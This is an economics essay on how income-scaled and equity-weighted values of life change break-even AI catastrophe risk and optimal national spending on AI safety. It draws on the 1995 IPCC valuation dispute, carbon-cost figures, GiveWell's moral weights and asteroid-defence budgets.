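An AI catastrophe would kill both rich and poor people, so a global assessment has to add up gains and losses across people who value an extra dollar very differently. Scaling the value of a life to income reflects the trade-off each person makes between safety and consumption. But when these values are added up in dollars, an American life counts as $10 million and the life of someone with a tenth of the income counts as about $1 million. The same proportional gain or loss then counts ten times as much for the American.

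Equity weights correct for this. The analyst multiplies each person's dollars by

*w* = (average consumption / own consumption)^*η*,

where *η* sets how strongly the weight favours poorer people. With *η* = 0, everyone's dollars count equally. With *η* = 1, a dollar counts for ten times as much when it goes to someone who consumes a tenth as much, and with *η* = 2 it counts for a hundred times as much. The usual choice for *η* is the curvature of utility, *γ*. Someone who wants to give extra priority to the worse off, as in Bostrom's prioritarian weighting, can pick a higher number.

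An equity weight applies to a person, so it multiplies everything that person could gain or lose, including both consumption and remaining life. Weighting poor people's lives but not their consumption would be much the same mistake as combining a US value of life with local consumption.

### An average of everyone's own answer

Take one person who consumes *c* a year, with *V*, *ℓ* and *B* (the value of their life, their medical gain and their consumption gain) defined as before. Success brings them *Vℓ* + *Bc* dollars, and a catastrophe costs them *V*. After multiplying both by *w* and adding up over everyone (the symbol Σ), going ahead has positive expected value when

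(1 − *p*) × Σ *w*(*Vℓ* + *Bc*) > *p* × Σ *wV*.

Since *k* is *V*/*c*, the consumption gain *Bc* equals *V* × *B*/*k*, and the condition becomes

*p*/(1 − *p*) < Σ *wV*(*ℓ* + *B*/*k*) / Σ *wV*.

The expression in brackets is one person's break-even odds. The world's break-even odds are therefore the average of everyone's break-even odds, weighted by *wV*, each person's equity weight times the value of their life.

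With an income elasticity of *ε*, the value of a life is proportional to *c*^*ε*, so a person's say is proportional to *c*^(*ε* − *η*), and people with different consumption have equal say only if *η* equals *ε*. Suppose one person consumes $50,000 a year and another consumes $5,000. If the elasticity is 1, the richer person has ten times the say without weights, they have the same say with *η* = 1, and the poorer person has ten times the say with *η* = 2. If the elasticity is 1.5, the richer person has about 32 times the say without weights and about three times the say with *η* = 1.

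Average consumption appears in every weight on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels. Measuring the weights against American consumption instead of world average consumption therefore changes nothing. The weights themselves also have no effect if everyone has the same break-even odds.

Setting *η* equal to curvature still counts a year of life somewhat more for richer people. The weight cancels differences in what a dollar is worth to each person, which leaves the utility of the year itself, and that is higher for richer people. On Jones's logarithmic curve, a year is worth 6 units of utility to an average American and 3.7 to someone who consumes a tenth as much, so the American's year counts 1.6 times as much. Matching *η* to the elasticity instead fits the view that a healthy year is equally good for everyone.

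### A world of two groups

Suppose the world consists of 1 billion people who consume $50,000 a year and 7 billion who consume $5,000. AI would give each person extra consumption worth 20 years of their current consumption. It would also give each rich person medicine worth a tenth of their remaining life, and each poor person medicine worth a twentieth, perhaps because new treatments reach poor countries late. The US value of a life is $10 million.

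If the elasticity is 1, *k* is 200 for both groups, and the consumption gain adds 20/200, or 0.1, to everyone's break-even odds. Those odds are then 0.20 for a rich person (a risk of 16.7 percent) and 0.15 for a poor person (a risk of 13.0 percent). The table shows the results when an analyst combines the two groups.

| Method | Break-even risk | Consumption's share of the benefit | Break-even risk, averted deaths only | Break-even risk, consumption only |
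|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform US value, unweighted dollars | 7.2% | 27% | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| Income-scaled value (elasticity 1), unweighted dollars | 15.2% | 56% | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| Income-scaled value, equity-weighted (*η* = 1) | 13.5% | 64% | 5.3% | 9.1% |

With the uniform US value of $10 million per life, a catastrophe that killed 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The medicine would save the equivalent of 100 million rich lives and 350 million poor ones, worth $4.5 quadrillion. Extra consumption of $1 million for each rich person and $100,000 for each poor person adds $1.7 quadrillion. The benefits total $6.2 quadrillion, so the odds are 6.2/80, which is a risk of 7.2 percent.

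That 7.2 percent is lower than the break-even risk of either group (13.0 and 16.7 percent), so it cannot be an average of the two. The method counts everyone's life equally but not everyone's money. It gives the poor a *k* of 2,000, so their 20 years of extra consumption add 0.01 to their odds instead of 0.1. An analyst who chose this method out of respect for the poor would reject, on behalf of 7 billion people, gambles that those people would accept.

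Scaling the value of a life to income cuts the loss from $80 quadrillion to $17 quadrillion and the medical gain from $4.5 quadrillion to $1.35 quadrillion. The consumption gain stays at $1.7 quadrillion, so its share of the total benefit doubles. The break-even risk is now 15.2 percent, which is between the two groups' break-even risks but closer to that of the rich, who make up an eighth of the population and carry 59 percent of the weight in the calculation.

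Average consumption is $10,625, so the equity weight is 0.2125 for the rich and 2.125 for the poor. With these weights, every life is worth $2.125 million and each person's extra consumption is worth $212,500. The world's odds are then the average across all people, one eighth of 0.20 plus seven eighths of 0.15, which corresponds to a risk of 13.5 percent. Consumption's share of the benefit rises again because the better medicine that the rich receive now counts for less.

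When AI only averts deaths, the uniform US value and equity weights give the same answer, because both count lives equally and there are no consumption gains to value wrongly. Income scaling gives a higher answer because the rich get better medicine and most of the weight. When AI only raises consumption, income scaling and equity weights give the same answer, because the rich and the poor gain the same percentage. The uniform US value then gives a risk less than a quarter as large.

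Most of the disagreement in the table therefore comes from using the US value with poor people's consumption. Adding equity weights to income-scaled values changes the break-even risk by less than two percentage points. Raising *η* to 2 lowers it only to 13.1 percent, and no weights can bring it below the 13.0 percent that poor people would choose for themselves.

Equity weights can also raise the acceptable risk. If the poor got the better medicine and the rich the worse, perhaps because poor countries have more preventable deaths, equity weights would raise the break-even risk from 14.6 percent with income scaling alone to 16.2 percent. Equity weights also raise it if the elasticity is 1.5 instead of 1. Poor people's *k* then falls to 63 and their break-even risk rises to 27 percent, and equity weights with a matching *η* raise the world's break-even risk from 19 to 26 percent.

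Equity weights matter more if the gains from growth are very unequal. If the rich gain 30 years of consumption and the poor only 10, with the original medicine and an elasticity of 1, income scaling gives a break-even risk of 15.8 percent. This is slightly higher than before because the total gain in dollars is larger. Equity weights lower the break-even risk to 10.6 percent.

A shortcut matches the full weighting only when both groups gain the same number of years of consumption. The weights value every life at $2.125 million, which is also the average value of a life in this world, so an analyst could apply that figure to everyone and leave consumption in unweighted dollars. If both groups gain 20 years of consumption, this gives the same 13.5 percent as the full weighting. If the rich gain 30 years and the poor gain 10, it gives 14.2 percent instead of 10.6, because the money that goes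 to the rich still counts in full.

### If the winners could pay

At a risk of 14 percent, the two methods give opposite answers about whether to go ahead in the original example. A rich person has an expected gain equivalent to $320,000, since an 86 percent chance of gaining a fifth of the value of a $10 million life outweighs a 14 percent chance of losing all of it. A poor person has an expected loss of $11,000. In total the rich gain $320 trillion and the poor lose $77 trillion, so the gamble is worth taking in unweighted dollars. Equity weights measure each person's gain or loss as a share of the value of that person's own life, and on this measure the many small losses of the poor outweigh the gains of the less numerous rich.

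Economists usually defend unweighted dollars with the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The gamble meets this criterion because if each rich person paid $77,000, split among seven poor people, the poor would break even and the rich would still be well ahead. With that compensation paid, the gamble would also be worth taking under equity weights.

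The criterion only requires that the payment be possible, though, and the poor are no better off if nobody makes it. With AI, the money would also have to change hands before the launch, because a catastrophe would leave nobody to pay or receive it. The case for unweighted dollars is therefore stronger when there is a real plan for sharing the gains.

### The values charities use

Some charities already make these trade-offs with equity weights. The foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) explained in a blog post that it uses logarithmic utility, so a dollar is worth 100 times more to someone who has 100 times less. That is an equity weight with *η* = 1, measured against an income of $50,000 rather than the world average.

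GiveWell, which recommends health and poverty programs to donors, assigns 1 unit of value to doubling one person's consumption for a year and 2.3 units to a year of healthy life (GiveWell 2025). It values averting a death at 84 to 134 units for a child under ten, 86 for a 40-year-old and 12 for someone over 80.

Comparing these with Jones's figures requires converting doublings of consumption into years of consumption. Doubling a person's consumption for a year takes an extra year's consumption in dollars, but the last of those dollars does less good than the first. With logarithmic utility, the doubling does as much good as the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, years of consumption would if every dollar did as much good as the first. A healthy year is therefore worth 2.3 × 0.69, or about 1.6, years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. For a 40-year-old, *k* is 86 × 0.69, or about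 60, compared with his 180.

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) says the foundation weights health 25 percent more heavily relative to income than GiveWell does. At that weight, a healthy year is worth about 2 years of consumption, a third of Jones's value.

These lower figures may be consistent with Jones's, because the programs serve some of the poorest people in the world. On his logarithmic curve, a year of life is worth 2 years of consumption to someone who consumes about $730 a year, and 1.6 years to someone who consumes about $490. The charities' values are roughly what the curve predicts for people that poor, although the charities arrived at them by other means.

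GiveWell's values come partly from a 2019 survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents gave preventing deaths more weight relative to raising consumption than GiveWell's staff had. GiveWell then raised the value of preventing a death to 100 units at any age, from 48 for a child and 85 for an adult. It later adjusted this value by age using a survey of about 70 donors.

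The survey answers are hard to turn into a single number. In 2025 the research group IDinsight tested improved versions of the questions for GiveWell. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* found that about a quarter of respondents in Kenya would choose saving one more child over any number of cash transfers. Taken literally, their answers imply an infinite *k*. These respondents would accept no risk from an AI that brought only growth, and in the two-group world their break-even risk would come from the medicine alone.

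It may be a mistake to take the answers literally. The question was about a program for other people's children, and IDinsight suggests that some respondents may have rejected the premise of the trade-off. A person can refuse to put a price on a child's life in a survey and still accept slightly more danger themselves for better pay.

GiveWell calls its weights a work in progress and says it is not satisfied with them. Some of its decisions would stay the same even if the weights changed a lot. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* estimates very roughly that $10,000 could double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year through cash transfers, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. If doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth 1 unit and averting a death is worth 100, the cash transfers are worth 15 units and the malaria program 200. Consumption would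 have to count for more than 13 times as much for the cash transfers to be worth more. Choices between programs with closer results are more sensitive to the weights. GiveWell expects that doubling the value of consumption would lift some income programs above its funding threshold.

Growth-risk models are sensitive in the same way. In Jones's richer model, with near-logarithmic utility and no medical gains, replacing his 6 with GiveWell's 1.6 raises the break-even risk from 35 to 59 percent. In the two-group world, giving the poor a *k* of 69 (100 units per death) and leaving the rich at 200 raises the equity-weighted risk from 13.5 to 24 percent. This probably overstates the change, because the poor in that world consume $5,000 a year. They are much better off than the people GiveWell tries to help, so Jones's curve would give them a higher *k*.

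### The 1995 row over climate deaths

Governments have already argued over whether to price lives by income. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was preparing a report with a chapter on the costs of global warming. The journalist Fred Pearce reported in New Scientist that the chapter's team, led by the economist David Pearce of University College London, valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones (*Global row over value of human life*, 1995).

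The chapter estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would do damage worth 1.5 to 2 percent of the world economy. Some estimates of the cost of cutting emissions were higher, so critics feared that governments would use the chapter as a reason to do nothing. *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World* (Lean, 1995) reported that other calculations put the damage at up to a quarter of the world's wealth each year. Those calculations valued all lives equally but also included other kinds of damage, so valuing lives equally explains only part of the gap.

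India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other ministers calling the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". The Global Commons Institute (GCI), a London pressure group that led much of the opposition, made the same objection at greater length in a submission. It also complained that the economists had not adjusted for lower prices in poor countries. At a meeting in Geneva in July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary of the chapter. They wanted one value for every life, preferably the higher one.

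David Pearce refused to revise the chapter. He said a common value might be legitimate but was not what the IPCC had asked for. He also said that an average value would hardly change the conclusions and that applying the rich-country value to everyone had no scientific basis. He told Times Higher Education that valuing everyone equally would end with countries "allocating all our national income to life-saving".

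That last objection has some force if poor people have to pay for their own safety. At $1.5 million a life, someone with an income of $1,000 a year would have to give up $150 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk. But in the delegates' case, rich countries had agreed to cut their emissions first, so much of the money would come from people who could afford it, and many of the lives at risk were in poor countries.

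The published version, the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, states that there is no consensus on how to value lives or add them up across countries. It also says that valuing every life at the global average could leave the total damage unchanged but assign more of it to the developing world, while valuing every life at the rich-country level would raise the total several times over.

Replacing income-scaled values of life with a global average leaves the total loss unchanged only if rich and poor people die in proportion to their numbers. Extinction meets that condition, so in the two-group world the loss is $17 quadrillion with either income-scaled values or the average of $2.125 million per life. If a disaster kills poor people disproportionately, the global average gives a larger loss than income scaling does.

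Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute also objected that the economists had assumed people in poor countries would stay poor, while other parts of the IPCC's work assumed they would get richer and so would be willing to pay more for safety. A model of AI that predicts fast growth should likewise let the value of the extra years rise with income, since people would live those years at a much higher standard of living.

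### A reply from welfare economics

Two years later, Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1997) answered the critics in a journal article, *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages*. They kept each country's own willingness to pay but proposed correcting for unfair differences in income when adding up damages across countries. They derived the correction from a utility function, which determines how much good a dollar does for each person, and a social welfare function, which determines how much each person's well-being counts.

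They found that the critics' uniform value is compatible with many, but not all, reasonable choices of these functions. This is because, under the formula for a person's say, weighting turns income-scaled values into a single value for everyone only when *η* equals the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.5, lives in rich countries still have a higher value after weighting if *η* = 1, and a lower one if *η* = 2.

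The reply also differs from the critics' proposal in how it treats everything other than deaths. A welfare-based weight applies to a lost harvest as well as a lost life, whereas raising only the value of life leaves the harvest valued in unweighted dollars. In the two-group world, this difference accounts for the gap between break-even risks of 13.5 percent and 7.2 percent.

The IPCC's next assessment (2001) favoured using an average value of a life. The IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages* cites an estimate of about 1 million euros for the average life in the world, and notes that applying it everywhere is equivalent to using income weights with an elasticity of 1. IPCC (2007) repeated the recommendation that studies use a uniform value.

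### How the newer carbon figures chose

The value of a life matters more to climate economics now than it did in 1995, because deaths make up more of the estimated damage. Economists summarise that damage as the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Carleton, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, estimated the part that comes from deaths at $36.6 a ton if emissions stay high, at least ten times what earlier studies had found. According to Common Dreams' *Is the Life of a Poor Person Worth Less*, the researchers valued deaths once by each country's income and once by average income worldwide.

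In its 2023 carbon figures, EPA based the value of a life on national income. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the federal government was counting climate deaths outside the United States for the first time, but at a lower value in poorer countries. The philosopher John Broome points out in *The value of life in the social cost of carbon* that this is inconsistent with how US agencies value American lives. They give every American life the same value, even though rich Americans would pay more for safety than poor ones, and this is implicitly an equity weight. EPA applied no such weight between countries.

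*Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler 2025) calculates how much the choice matters. In the paper's model, 83 percent of the deaths from an extra ton of emissions occur in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and only 2 percent occur in Europe. The number and location of the deaths are the same in every row of the table, and only the valuation differs.

| Valuation | Social cost of a metric ton of carbon dioxide in 2025 |
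|---|---|
| Each life valued in proportion to national income (EPA's approach) | $237 |
| Every life at the global average value | $380 |
| Equity weights, measured against US income | $3,567 |
| Equity weights with extra priority for the worse off, measured against US income | $11,839 |

Moving from national values to one global average raises the cost by 60 percent. (Quoting an NPR story, illuminem reports that this change nearly doubles EPA's draft figure.) The jump to $3,567 is much larger, partly because the weights also apply to damage other than deaths and partly because of the unit: a weighted cost of $3,567 means that the ton does as much harm as taking that amount from an average American. Taking it from someone poorer would do more harm, so the figure would have been smaller if Bressler had measured it against the world's average income.

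An earlier paper, *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, found that weighted estimates can differ by a factor of about a hundred depending on which region's income is the reference. A government that compares such an estimate with the cost of cutting emissions has to express that cost in the same weighted dollars for the comparison to mean much. Growth-risk models avoid this problem if the same weights apply to both sides of the comparison, because the reference income cancels.

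Bressler argues that the valuation of lives now matters more than the discount rate, which economists had long considered the most important choice in these models. William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern famously disagreed about discounting, and switching from Nordhaus's approach to Stern's multiplies the cost in Bressler's model by 4. The valuations in the table differ by a factor of 50. The White House budget office authorised income weighting in its 2023 guidance, which has since been rescinded.

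### When deaths are on one side only

Climate figures depend heavily on the value of a life because cutting emissions costs money and mostly saves lives rather than risking them. A higher value of a life therefore raises a policy's benefits but has little effect on its cost. The policy passes if the value of the lives saved and other damage avoided is greater than the cost. A measure that costs $300 for each ton it prevents fails at EPA's $237 per ton and passes at the $380 that comes from a global average value of a life.

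AI that brings better medicine averts some deaths and risks causing others, so changing the relative values of rich and poor lives has only a limited effect. Across the three methods in the two-group table, the break-even risk from averted deaths alone ranges only from 5.3 to 7.4 percent.

If AI brought only growth, the problem would be much more like the climate case, because all the deaths would come from the catastrophe. The acceptable risk would then be 2.1 percent with the uniform US value and 9.1 percent with either of the other two methods. The delegates in Geneva wanted the rich-country value because it would make rich countries do more to protect people in poor ones, but in a growth-risk model the same value is weighed against poor people's own extra consumption.

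## How does the choice affect what a country should spend on AI safety?

Like cutting carbon emissions, AI safety research costs money and, if it works, prevents deaths, so the value of a life does not cancel. If *N* people each have a life worth *V*, cutting the probability of catastrophe by Δ*p* is worth

Δ*p* × *V* × *N*.

The cut is worth buying if it costs less than that.

The same cut in risk is worth Δ*p* × *k* years of consumption to one person, so the $100,000 that an American would pay to remove a 1 percent risk equals 1.8 years of consumption. The value of a life therefore determines how many dollars to spend, and *k* determines what share of income to spend.

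### Jones's calculation

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much of its income the United States should spend on making it safer. A catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of a ten-year period. During those years people divide their income between consumption and safety, and they care only about their own lives, not about future generations. The best level of spending satisfies

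*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *W*,

where *x* is spending on safety, *δ* is the risk of extinction, *W* is the utility of the life people have left after the ten years, and *β* discounts that utility to the present. The left side is what one more dollar of consumption is worth. The right side is what one more dollar of safety is worth, which is the amount by which it lowers the risk times the life it protects. The condition can also be written as

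*s*/(1 − *s*) = *h* × *δ* × *k*,

where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety and *h* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Here *k* covers only the years after the period ends.

In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of this removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent, and each further year's GDP would halve what remains of it. A life is worth $10 million today and $7.5 million after ten years, or about 120 years of consumption once discounted. The curvature of utility is 2.

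| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP, each year for ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |

Halving the value of a life has the same effect as halving the risk, because only their product enters the calculation. Valuing a life at $5 million instead of $10 million therefore changes the result as much as putting the risk at 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, and estimates of the risk differ by much more than a factor of two.

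Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. On average, the best amount to spend on AI safety was 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

### Counting all ten years of the cost

These shares are too high given the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8 percent of a yearly consumption of $56,000 for ten years comes to about $88,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life.

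The mismatch comes from the length of the period. People give up consumption for ten years, but the model compares their sacrifice with a remaining life measured in single years of consumption. Measured in ten-year periods, that life is worth about 12 units, not 120. (Jones's own figures show the problem: people would pay 60 percent of one year's GDP to be rid of the whole removable risk, and the recommended spending adds up to 158 percent.)

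Dividing the value of a life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so each published share now applies to a risk ten times as large. With the lower value, the best share to spend on AI safety is 15.8 percent if the risk is 10 percent, and 8.3 percent if the risk is 5 percent. It is zero at the baseline risk of 1 percent and stays at zero until the risk reaches about 2.4 percent. The best share would also be zero in more of the simulations.

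Large budgets may still be justified. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The result also depends on a guess about how effectively spending reduces the risk. On Jones's curve, the second trillion dollars reduces it nearly as much as the first, but a real program would presumably start with the cheapest and most effective measures.

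In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP. That is about $294 for each of 340 million Americans, so at $10 million a life, the spending has to cut the risk by at least 1 in 34,000 to be worthwhile. On the baseline curve, it would cut the risk by only about 1 in 90,000. If the risk is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the same spending would cut it by about 1 in 18,000 and would be worthwhile.

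### What the money would buy

Nobody knows which curve is right, partly because it isn't clear what the money would pay for. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable.

Unlike research, slowing down postpones medical advances, so it leads to deaths as well as financial costs. The earlier benchmark of about 0.8 percentage points of risk for a year's delay therefore applies again.

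The distinction also applies to the computing power that AI companies use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) compares two ways for a lab to get more computing power for safety research. If the lab takes it from customers, they mostly lose services, and every new capability stays on schedule. Taking it from research on stronger models delays those capabilities and everything they would provide.

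Gan limits how much service customers may lose, then looks for the lowest risk of catastrophe within that limit. If customers may lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress, or about two months' worth, extra safety research at their expense cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent. In a less dangerous scenario, it cuts the risk from 25 to 14 percent. These results depend on judgments about risk and are not forecasts. As in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan puts no price on a life.

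### The share in other countries

If the income elasticity is 1, *k* is the same in every country, and so is the best share of GDP to spend on AI safety. A poor country would therefore spend far fewer dollars per person than the United States.

With any other elasticity the share changes. The table uses Jones's equation for a risk of 10 percent, counting all ten years of the cost. (The published version of the model would give the same shares for a 1 percent risk.)

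| Consumption relative to the US | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| One quarter | 23.2% | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| One ninth | 27% | 15.8% | 4% |
| One twentieth | 32% | 15.8% | 0% |

Jones gives an approximate condition for spending nothing. By this approximation, the first dollar spent on safety in the baseline yields about three dollars of benefit, so it stops being worthwhile when *k* falls below a third of the US level. With an elasticity of 1.5, *k* is proportional to the square root of income, so this happens at about a ninth of US income. Without the approximation, the first dollar yields 4.2 dollars of benefit and the threshold is about an eighteenth of US income, which is why the table still shows some spending at a ninth.

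A lower risk raises the income below which a country should spend nothing. If the risk is 5 percent and the country's elasticity is 1.5, that income is about 22 percent of the US level, and many middle-income countries would fall below it.

The table treats each country as if its safety depended only on its own spending, but all countries would share the risk, and any reduction would depend on their total spending. A country with a hundredth of US GDP that spent 15.8 percent of it would get only a hundredth of the reduction that the same share buys the United States. The shares make more sense as the rate each country would choose for a levy that every country paid. With an elasticity of 1, all countries would choose the same rate. With an elasticity of 1.5, poorer countries would choose a lower rate, and the poorest would vote against any levy.

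### Whose lives to count

The budget for reducing a shared risk depends on whose lives the planner counts and how much each life is worth. The next table shows the value of cutting the risk by one percentage point to three planners. The income-scaled row assumes an elasticity of 1, so a life in every country is worth 116 years of income, as in the US ($10 million divided by an income of $86,000). The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at about $126 trillion at market exchange rates.

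| Planner | Value of a one-point cut in risk | In years of output | Smallest cut that justifies $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lives only, at $10 million | $34 trillion | 1.1 (US) | 1 in 34,000 |
| All lives, at income-scaled values | $147 trillion | 1.2 (world) | 1 in 147,000 |
| All lives, at $10 million | $830 trillion | 6.6 (world) | 1 in 830,000 |

The world could not pay $830 trillion for one percentage point of safety. Even spread over ten years, that would take about two thirds of world output. The income-scaled figure of $147 trillion would take about 12 percent over the same period, which is a lot but possible. At purchasing power parity, world output is $223 trillion, which raises the income-scaled figure to $259 trillion. The OECD's global value of $2.7 million per life gives $224 trillion.

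Using the US value for everyone can still make sense for a small program that rich countries pay for. In the previous section's world of 1 billion rich and 7 billion poor people, with an elasticity and equity weight of 1, every life has a weighted value of $2.125 million. A one-point cut in risk is then worth $170 trillion in weighted dollars. The cost needs weighting as well, so the most the planner would spend depends on who pays:

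- If everyone pays in proportion to their consumption, the limit is $170 trillion.
- If only the rich pay, each dollar of cost has a weight of 0.2125, and the limit rises to $800 trillion, exactly what it would be with every life at $10 million.
- If only the poor pay, the limit is $80 trillion.

So the rich-country value that delegates asked for in Geneva in 1995 is right for spending small sums of rich people's money on everyone's safety, but not for deciding what a poor country should pay.

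### What governments pay to stop asteroids

A large asteroid could kill everyone on Earth, and governments already spend money on defending against one. In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) calculated the value of life that would justify US spending on asteroid defence. A country that deflects an asteroid also protects every other country, as it would by making AI safer.

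Chevalier estimates the yearly risk of an asteroid impact fatal to all or much of the United States at 2.4 in a million. She guesses that the American program, which deflected a harmless asteroid in a 2022 test, has halved that risk. Over ten years, that would reduce the risk by 12 in a million and prevent about 4,100 expected deaths among 340 million people. If the program costs $3 billion, a generous estimate, the implied value is roughly $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

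The estimate is rough, and one of its assumptions makes the implied value too low. About two fifths of the risk comes from asteroids big enough to destroy a city but not a country, but the calculation assumes that any such impact on the US would kill the whole population. Excluding these asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. Chevalier notes that the value would also be higher if the deflection test went better than planners expected or if monitoring costs were included, but thinks spending is probably still low by the usual standard.

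Jones's comparison with Covid implies a similar figure. The United States lost about 4 percent of GDP in responding to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. If the response had removed all of that risk, the cost would have been about $1.1 million per life. The response removed only part of the risk, so the true cost per life was higher. Jones doesn't regard the spending as optimal.

At $0.75 million a life, the optimal spending on AI safety in Jones's model with the full ten years of cost is zero unless the risk is above about 24 percent. Whether to use that value depends on why governments spend so little. Perhaps people consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, which the next section discusses. Chevalier also suggests that the public may care a lot but find very small probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey, 60 percent of American adults called asteroid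 defence a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent thought the agency shouldn't do it.

Extinction risk may make people less willing to invest in the future. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people can partly offset their own mortality by having children, but nothing offsets the extinction of everyone, so a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient. For someone who discounts the future at 1 percent a year and has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, the present value of remaining life is about 29 years. Adding an extinction risk of 1 percent a year that nobody can remove lowers this to 22 years, which also reduces the incentive to pay for safety. In Jones's model, by contrast, a higher risk leads to more spending because money can remove half of it.

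### Leaving it to others

Europe's spending on asteroid defence is consistent with a value of life that rises in proportion to income. Europe's GDP per person is about half the US level, studies put its VSL at about half the US figure, and Chevalier estimates that it spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence. US and European spending therefore fall short of what their usual VSLs imply by a similar proportion. Other countries spend almost nothing, although an extinction-level impact would kill their people as well.

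Budgets have changed since then. European governments agreed in November 2025 to spend €955 million on space safety over three years, an increase of 30 percent, including a joint mission with Japan to the asteroid Apophis, according to ESA's *Boost in funding expands Space Safety programme* (2025). NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $304 million for planetary defence in 2026 but $81 million in 2028, mainly because spending on an asteroid-hunting telescope winds down. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that Congress gave the telescope more than the White House requested for 2026.

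When one country's spending protects everyone, other countries can free-ride, and how large this problem looks depends on the value assigned to a life. If the value of a life has an income elasticity of 1, the United States has about a quarter of the world's total willingness to pay, because it has about a quarter of world output. An American government that counted only American lives would then reject any project whose worldwide benefits were less than four times its cost. If every life is valued at $10 million, Americans account for only 4 percent of the total, so the same government would reject projects with benefits up to 24 times their cost. For a country with 1 percent of world output, the ratio is 100 even with an elasticity of 1.

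Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI than for asteroids, since nobody profits from increasing the risk of an asteroid strike. If the United States limits AI development, other countries could gain by speeding up, especially poorer ones, where extra income does more good. AI companies face the same incentive, which Jones described to Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma in which each lab reasons that the others will race anyway and that it may be safer than they are.

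### The case from American lives alone

A government could decide to spend heavily without counting the benefits to anyone abroad. Shulman and Thornley make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* for a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

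An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9, so the cut saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at once and the benefit arrives after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under the assumptions they find most reasonable, a cut of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

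Most of the package is for pandemics, and the part for AI costs at most $10 billion. The calculation easily supports spending that much, but not the hundreds of billions that Jones's model can recommend. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it cuts the risk by 1 in 65,000.

Unlike the result for the break-even risk from medicine, the case for this package can fail if a life is worth less. The package passes the cautious test only if a life is worth at least $4.3 million, and the more favourable test if it is worth at least $0.6 million. In a middle-income country with as many people as the United States and a VSL of $750,000, the package would fail the cautious test and pass the more favourable one.

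Counting lives worldwide changes the result more than adjusting the dollar value of each life. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives worldwide. Even on the cautious assumptions, the package then passes a cost-benefit test at any average value above about $157,000 a life, far below the OECD's global figure. Shulman and Thornley therefore suggest that countries share the cost. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious assumptions, but worthwhile for a coalition.

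### Cheaper lives abroad

If foreign lives count, though, a country has to compare AI safety with other ways of saving them. The programs in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), which include malaria nets and vitamin A supplements, save a life for about $3,500 to $5,500. The catastrophe package would cost $80,000 per life saved worldwide if it cut the risk by 0.1 points, and $16,000 if it cut the risk by 0.5 points.

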